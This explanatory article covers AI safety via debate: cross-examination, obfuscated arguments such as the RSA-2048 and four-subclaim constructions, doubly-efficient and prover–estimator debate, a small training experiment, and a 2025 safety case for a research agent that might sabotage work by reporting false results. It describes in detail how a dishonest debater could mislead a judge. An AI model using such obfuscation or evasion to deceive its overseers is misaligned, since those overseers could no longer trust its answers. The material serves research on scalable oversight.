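The NEXP result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Barnes told Filan was "a totally unreasonable assumption". In the map example, the honest debater has to find one matching pair among an astronomical number of regions. The team had hoped real models would have clever shortcuts for some problems of this size.

Cross-examination also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, including how the other's saved copies will answer, on the grounds that both debaters are copies of one model. A reader of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues doubted this, because two copies can work on different things. If two copies of a person race to solve separate puzzles, neither will know much about the other's puzzle. Someone replied that the debaters could share the model's internal activity as well as its weights, so that a single model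 produces both sides' moves, but admitted to being fairly uncertain about such details.

The honest debater can question the copy about a single ambiguous phrase before choosing a step to challenge, so it doesn't need to predict anything. But it can't ask about every bit of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Barnes and Christiano concluded in December 2020 that limited debaters can establish only conclusions in a much smaller class, called MA, whose proofs are of manageable length and can be checked quickly with the help of random choices. A reader suggested that each debater write out its full argument at the start, so that the opponent could quote any contradiction or unsupported step. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down, though it was close to how debates would probably run in practice.

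*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a precise version of this approach. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other names a step it claims is wrong, and the judge reads only the text needed to check that step. The judge's work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so increasing the number from a million to a trillion only doubles the bound on that work. Each debater needs to run the computation only once, so debaters with realistic computing power can use the protocol, as long as the argument can be written out in steps that people could check.

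The same paper uses saved copies to make fair random choices, which a debate needs when a step could reasonably go either way. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either copy chooses at random, the result is random, and neither copy can control it without knowing the other's number.

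### Substitutes for human debaters

OpenAI tested its rules on people, who can't be copied, so the team needed games that would give human debaters similar reasons to be consistent. The first substitute was backtracking. If a debater's answer to a question about an earlier statement surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the round in which the statement appeared. The debater confirms the answer, and the opponent can make different choices from there. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, both players must have been able to predict the answers they wanted to use, much as if those answers had been commitments from the start.

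Backtracking depends on good faith. A player who is losing could keep giving surprising answers, or keep claiming to be surprised, and the debate would never end. Barnes and Christiano asked debaters to reduce surprises by telling each other in advance how they would answer.

The second substitute used teams of two. In the 2019 version, one player from each team debates while the partners wait outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of a statement, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to that statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which answer came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team.

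Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version, and readers quickly found faults in it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with only a 30% chance of winning should challenge even if it suspects nothing. The challenge also shows Alice's partner the rest of the debate, which could give her team an advantage.

One reader proposed that Alice ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and his partner disagree. But Bob and his partner could agree to answer "yes" to everything. Another reader suggested reversing the question for one of them at random, but this would limit Alice to questions that are easy to reverse. Alice could also beat an honest team by asking something so obscure that the two players would probably disagree.

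Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version, in which the partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the questions. This gives debaters a reason to leave their partners clear notes about what they mean.

### Possible ways around cross-examination

A dishonest debater would benefit from choosing a meaning at random, so that the opponent can't predict it, and having all its copies stick to that choice. The copies can't do this, because the opponent is another copy of the same model and would know any choice they could agree on.

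Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, partners must play the same move or lose, and they can't coordinate in secret. If partners choose at random, they match only a third of the time. If they follow a fixed rule, the other team knows it and can play the winning move. The researchers think such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would want to keep. Models in training might therefore keep changing strategy or behave strangely instead of settling on honesty.

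A debater can also give answers that commit it to nothing, such as that a claim is "framed in the wrong way" and is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues reply that the debater shouldn't be able to use the claim later, because the opponent can quote the answer. But the judge has to recognise the answer as evasive, and sometimes the debater is right that the claim is badly framed. Michael and colleagues similarly point out that a judge can't always identify lies with confidence.

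The team also worried that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to force a draw, but they gave no example. One possibility is repeated questioning, since debaters may question earlier answers as well as claims. A debater could ask what "below the waterline" means, then ask about a word in the answer, and so on until the judge has no time left to consider the physics.

Honest debaters can also look inconsistent under cross-examination. A debater who writes "the iceberg's displacement" may not have thought about the air at all, so its copies may answer differently without any intention to mislead. If an honest copy gives an odd answer 5% of the time, an opponent who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one to show the judge. One reader asked about honest arguments that use the same symbol for a number in one place and its square in another, but thought showing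 the judge the context would probably solve this.

Cross-examination detects changes in a debater's answers, so it may miss a bias that never changes, such as the small distortions that Holland and colleagues studied. In their model, the questioner can normally challenge only one estimate at a time, and each estimate may be close enough to the truth to survive a challenge. They propose letting the questioner also challenge the average error over many rounds.

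The smallest bias this check is proved to catch shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*, where *W* is the number of rounds the check covers. By the paper's formulas, it must cover more than 256 rounds to catch any of the biases that the ordinary check is proved to let through. The judge has to do more work as *W* grows, but an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time when its answer is right, and a debater whose bias is large enough to detect wins at most once in 150 debates. Holland and colleagues have not tested these theoretical results on language models.

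### The lack of tests with AI debaters

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have let AI debaters cross-examine saved copies of each other. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier debate experiments and described none that used this method. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested many pairings of debaters and judges, but in what it calls a "simple form of debate". In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues, a proposer and a critic argued about a complete solution without questioning earlier versions of each other.

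The practical evidence therefore comes from OpenAI's debates between people, who used the substitutes. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they give no win rates. Barnes told Filan cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with. She also thought changing the rules had fixed the ambiguity problem, a stronger conclusion than the published evidence supports.

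## Flaws that neither debater can locate

Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater stick to one meaning, but the honest debater still has to know which claim to challenge. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible with an obfuscated argument, which is a large argument for a false conclusion, containing an error that neither debater can find. The honest debater knows there is an error because it knows the conclusion is false, but it can only guess where the error is.

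The 2020 rules on objections, definitions and consistency work by making the dishonest debater commit to its claims. They don't help against an obfuscated argument, because the debater making it can commit to every claim, answer every question consistently and let its opponent choose where to continue.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. No known method can find those primes on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 is prime.

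The honest debater says RSA-2048 isn't prime. A test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. The honest debater runs a more reliable test on RSA-2048 and gives a proof that the test works.

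The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. It picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

Together these claims would prove the conclusion, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. One of the claims is false, and the dishonest debater chooses X so that each seems equally likely to be the false one. An honest debater who always knew which claim to challenge could factor RSA-2048.

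(Barnes and Christiano's version doesn't stop at the square root. In that version, the honest debater can choose correctly in the first round, because one prime factor lies below the square root and the other above it, but after that it has to guess.)

In each further round, the dishonest debater splits the disputed range in two again. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ranges, and the honest debater has reached the one with the factor only if it guessed correctly every time. The probability of this is

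(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1%.

After one wrong guess, every later claim in the debate is true. A 95% chance of reaching the false claim at least once would require about 3,070 debates, and each extra round doubles that number.

The scoring rule from the December update doesn't help much. An honest debater who gives the final claim a 1-in-1,024 chance of being false will score better on average than an opponent who claims to be certain. But nearly all of that advantage comes from the one debate in 1,024 that reaches the factor. A dishonest debater who raises the same doubt about a correct argument loses only about 0.001 per debate under the logarithmic score.

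Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than finding a factor. So the opponent would probably have found any error in the proof, but could fail to find a factor even if one existed. The problem is harder when the honest debater can't explain such a difference to the judge.

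### One false subclaim out of four

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false statement F. It uses statements of the form "B ⇒ A", meaning "if B, then A", which logicians count as false only when B is true and A is false.

The dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims, A and A ⇒ F. It then picks two more such statements, B and C. It defends A with the subclaims

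- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

and defends A ⇒ F with the subclaims

- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

The reasoning is valid at every step, so if all four subclaims were true, F would be true. Exactly one of them is false:

| A | B or C | The false subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

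If A, B and C each seem equally likely to be true or false to both debaters, independently of the others, each subclaim has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. The dishonest debater can split each subclaim again in the same way. A true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false, so after ten levels only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

A judge would be suspicious of a debater who talked like this, so in ordinary language the dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that sounds relevant and that an honest debater might make. The subclaim should be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the subclaim is false, assuming it should make the wrong answer easier to defend. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending a true claim or has collected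 so many false assumptions that it can easily support its answer.

### Obfuscated arguments about physics

Barnes and Christiano published argument trees of this kind for three physics problems, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake and saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim. They thought it was possible to build such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied.

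A reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread its doubt evenly, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws. Nobody had tested this systematically, so an expert new to the argument might do better. But according to the reply, AI models may be better than people at building obfuscated arguments.

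Such arguments also appeared in free-text debates, including one in which the debaters took turns explaining and questioning. It is less clear how much the arguments helped the dishonest debater there, because it could also use ambiguity, deliberately misread its opponent or draw attention away from its weak points. The structured rules made those easier tactics less effective, which gives a dishonest debater more reason to use obfuscation.

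### Why an honest argument can look the same

The honest argument for a difficult answer can also be long, with many steps that all have to be correct. A dishonest opponent can say that it contains an error but that it doesn't know where. The judge then sees the same dispute over the final claim whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater says the claim is true, and the other says it has a small chance of being false. The claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the obfuscated one.

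An honest debater may have to argue in a way that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, so the judge can't rely on that mismatch to recognise an obfuscated argument. An expert often relies on concepts and shortcuts learned from experience, but can't use them when every step must make sense to a layperson.

A reader suggested holding a debate about whether the dishonest debater's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved many similar problems may feel that one approach is clean and another is messy without being able to prove it. The opponent's failure to find an error isn't decisive either, since Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed an incorrect proof for years.

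### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models would have shortcuts through enormous arguments, but they later called that hope overly optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

A yes-or-no problem is in MA if a polynomial-time checker that can toss coins is able to verify a proof of polynomial length, in the following sense:

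- If the answer is yes, there is a proof that the checker accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the answer is no, the checker accepts any supposed proof with a probability of at most 1/3.

Repeating the check enough times makes the chance of error as small as we like. MA is named after Merlin, a wizard who can find any proof, and Arthur, who has ordinary powers and must check the proof. Most complexity theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved this.

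Debate can still handle arguments that are too large for an unaided person. But unless an argument is robust enough for random checks to find an error fairly quickly, it may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that arguments this small or robust can't justify many important decisions.

A protocol could require both debaters to write out their whole cases first, so that each can quote from the other's. But this works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it doesn't get beyond MA either.

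Barnes and Christiano see no need for a complicated debate if the developer has the resources to check every step. Both debaters could write out complete proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), proposes a protocol in which a debater writes out the argument in steps and the judge checks only one disputed step. Obfuscation fails because the opponent can run the same computation and compare the results line by line.

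*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps university students learn. An AI system must find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Deciding whether a study has clear flaws requires human judgement, so the AI system predicts what a person would decide about every study, and a person judges only the prediction that the opposing debater disputes. The number of human judgements stays constant as the review gets longer, and the honest debater can win even if its opponent has far more computing power.

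The drawback is that the written argument is long. Recursion would shorten it. Suppose a model's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If the opponent first picks one of the model's steps and the model explains only that one, the debaters write only about 2,000 steps. But the model can now include steps whose correctness neither side can determine, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

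*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether the model can answer the kind of question it claims to answer. In a debate about a number like RSA-2048, the opponent could secretly choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the model whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Because the opponent chose the primes, it can check the copy's answer and expose a model that falsely claims the ability. The planted question has to look like the ones in the debate, or the copy could behave differently when tested.

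For some problems, nobody can plant a question this way. Cryptographic hash functions scramble their input so that one can't work backwards from the output. An opponent can still pose the task of finding an input that gives a particular output, by choosing an input first and calculating its output. But if the task is to find an input that gives a rare kind of output, the opponent must search for one like everyone else. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". In reply, the researchers conceded that they couldn't yet make the protocol work and said that a different one with better properties was coming.

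### How prover–estimator debate works

That protocol was prover–estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the prover both divide the argument and choose where to continue. The estimator only gives probabilities, so it never has to point to a flaw.

The prover begins by answering yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then picks yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round has the following steps:

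1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw based on these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed procedure works out whether the current claim would then be true.
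5. The prover gains if this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's reward is the exact opposite.
6. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's decision about the claim replaces the random draw. The judge bases this decision on evidence from a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate, so the prover can't adapt its evidence to earlier rounds.

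The prover's reward in each round is

*w* × *s* × (*z* − *p*),

where *p* is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and *z* is 1 if the draw or the judge makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The prover sets *s* to +1 if it says that *p* is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The weight *w* grows from round to round.

### Why an obfuscated argument earns nothing

Suppose a dishonest prover uses ten rounds to split its argument into 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator knows the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of zero, so the prover does not receive the opening reward.

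The estimator treats the false claim as equally likely to be anywhere in the argument. When the prover picks one half of the argument, the estimator gives that half a 50% chance of being correct. This rises to 75% in the next round, then 87.5%, and finally 1,023 out of 1,024. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing on average from the comparisons between rounds.

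If the prover says in the last round that the probability is too low, it gains 1/1,024 when the claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. Its average reward, before the weight, is

(1,023/1,024) × (1/1,024) − (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 0.

An honest estimator can therefore defend itself by admitting that it doesn't know where the error is. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an argument whose flaw neither debater can locate to a large program written as a single function. The program is probably full of bugs, but both the reviewer and the programmer may be unable to say where they are.

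### Why the honest prover needs a stable argument

An honest prover faces the opposite problem, because a dishonest estimator can pretend to doubt a true claim. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 20%. The prover says that this is too low and offers three true subclaims. If the estimator now admits that they are true, its answers are inconsistent and the prover earns 0.8, before the weight. To stay consistent, the estimator has to spread its false doubt over the subclaims:

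| How the subclaims support the claim | Least damaging consistent lie | Error on each subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| All three must be true | An 80% chance that exactly one is false | 27 percentage points |
| Any two are enough | An 80% chance that exactly two are false | 53 percentage points |

When all three subclaims are necessary, the error on each is a third of the original 80-point error. After a few more rounds, it becomes too small to hurt the estimator much. When any two are enough, the error shrinks only by a factor of 1.5.

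Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this factor *ρ* and describe an argument with a small *ρ* as stable. They multiply the rewards by *ρ* in each round, so that a lie costs the estimator at least as much when it finally comes out. The weight in the last round is fixed at 1, however, so a larger *ρ* means smaller rewards earlier on. With *d* levels of subclaims, the honest prover can be sure of an average reward of only

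1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹.

For example, if each claim in an argument splits into three subclaims, ten levels of splitting produce 59,049 claims at the bottom. The guaranteed reward is about 1/86 if any two of the three subclaims are always enough to support the claim above them. If all three are always necessary, it is about 1/177,000, and training would barely favour the honest prover.

Researchers who combine scientific studies often check for a similar kind of stability by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion depends on it. An honest prover can make its argument more stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and letting the majority decide, a technique that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

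The pieces of evidence have to be independent of each other, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are. If three studies relied on the same faulty data, all three could be wrong. The judge would have to notice the shared data, or the debaters would also have to debate whether the studies are independent.

### What the guarantees say

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. One is that an honest prover receives at least the reward above against any estimator, as long as it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. The other is that if a prover answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, some estimator can limit its average reward to at most

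*a*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*,

where *η* is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Stability is therefore needed to make debate useful, but a dishonest prover can't profit from its absence.

Together the results imply that training should favour correct answers. Suppose the honest prover lacks the necessary knowledge on at most 1% of questions and lacks a stable argument on at most another 1%. If the players are close enough to their best strategies and *η* is small enough, the prover gives wrong answers on fewer than 5% of questions. Developers could also check whether training has worked without needing an answer key, because a low average reward for the prover would show that something had gone wrong.

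The guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge may still reward the wrong player in a particular debate. It also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then finds a good response, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

The estimator's work grows roughly in proportion to

*q* × 2³𐞥 × *n* × *d*² ÷ *η*²,

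where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round and *n* is the length of the question. One more subclaim per round makes the work more than eight times as large. An unstable argument is also expensive, because *η* must be small compared with the honest prover's reward. In the example with ten levels, this makes the bound on the estimator's work about four million times as large when all three subclaims are necessary as when any two are enough.

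The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator's strategy by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in a real debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure can't be run.

### Barnes's doubts

In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with her comment.

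Barnes's main objection was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, where the problem was to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one that is long and depends on every step. Prover–estimator debate gives the honest prover almost no more reward than the dishonest prover, who gets none. Barnes said she had always thought the hard part was getting honest arguments accepted, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

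Jacob Pfau, who worked on the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she didn't consider the result a significant advance. He thought most people who knew about the problem should see it as one, unless they already understood that obfuscation threatens only the usefulness of debate, which was close to Barnes's own view.

The disagreement matters less if honest debaters usually have stable arguments. Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might be harder to construct than she had suggested in 2020, and that her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing translated texts. The model may translate a sentence correctly without having a short argument that would convince a person the translation is right.

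Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. The judge could then trust the proof about the primality test, even though it depends on every step being correct, and still reject the argument about ranges of factors. Prover–estimator debate doesn't make this distinction.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both players have the same knowledge and abilities, as copies of one model would. He also suggested letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context. A much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

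Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments are available. The debaters would see a textbook proof, hidden from the judge, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

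### Guan and Hou's training experiment

The small models that Guan and Hou trained in this protocol did not become reliably truthful. The researchers knew the answers to the questions, so they could measure how accurate the estimator's probabilities were, how well the prover divided its claims and how the prover adapted to the estimator.

Guan and Hou compared the failures with the assumptions behind the theorem and concluded that the incentives don't match what gradient-based training produces. The theorem describes players that have already found good strategies, but a real prover starts learning against a poor estimator and can get more reward by predicting the estimator's errors than by giving sound arguments. If the estimator doesn't correct those errors quickly, training reinforces that strategy.

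However, the experiment's rewards differed from those in the theoretical protocol, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The guarantee for an honest prover also requires that the prover can answer its own subclaims, and the model used may have been too small to do so. The experiment therefore shows that prover–estimator debate can fail in practice, but not whether stronger models trained with the protocol's exact rewards would fail too.

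### What the 2025 safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate and continue training it after deployment. The safety case rests on four claims:

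1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A protocol like prover–estimator debate is meant to support the claim that good play implies honesty. A guarantee that this holds on average may be enough for research, where one false result among many usually does limited damage, but not for tasks where a single dishonest answer could cause a catastrophe.

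Even a perfect theorem about the best strategies wouldn't show that the agent had learned them. Developers would need evidence that training had explored enough strategies, including ones a model might deliberately avoid trying. Guan and Hou's results suggest that this evidence could be hard to get. To be useful, the agent would also need stable arguments for enough of its research conclusions.

The safety case also depends on the people who judge the final claims. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently rated pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. Irving replied that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if the debate worked as intended, although some protocols might withstand certain kinds of error. He was particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people want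 to believe that new safety methods will work.
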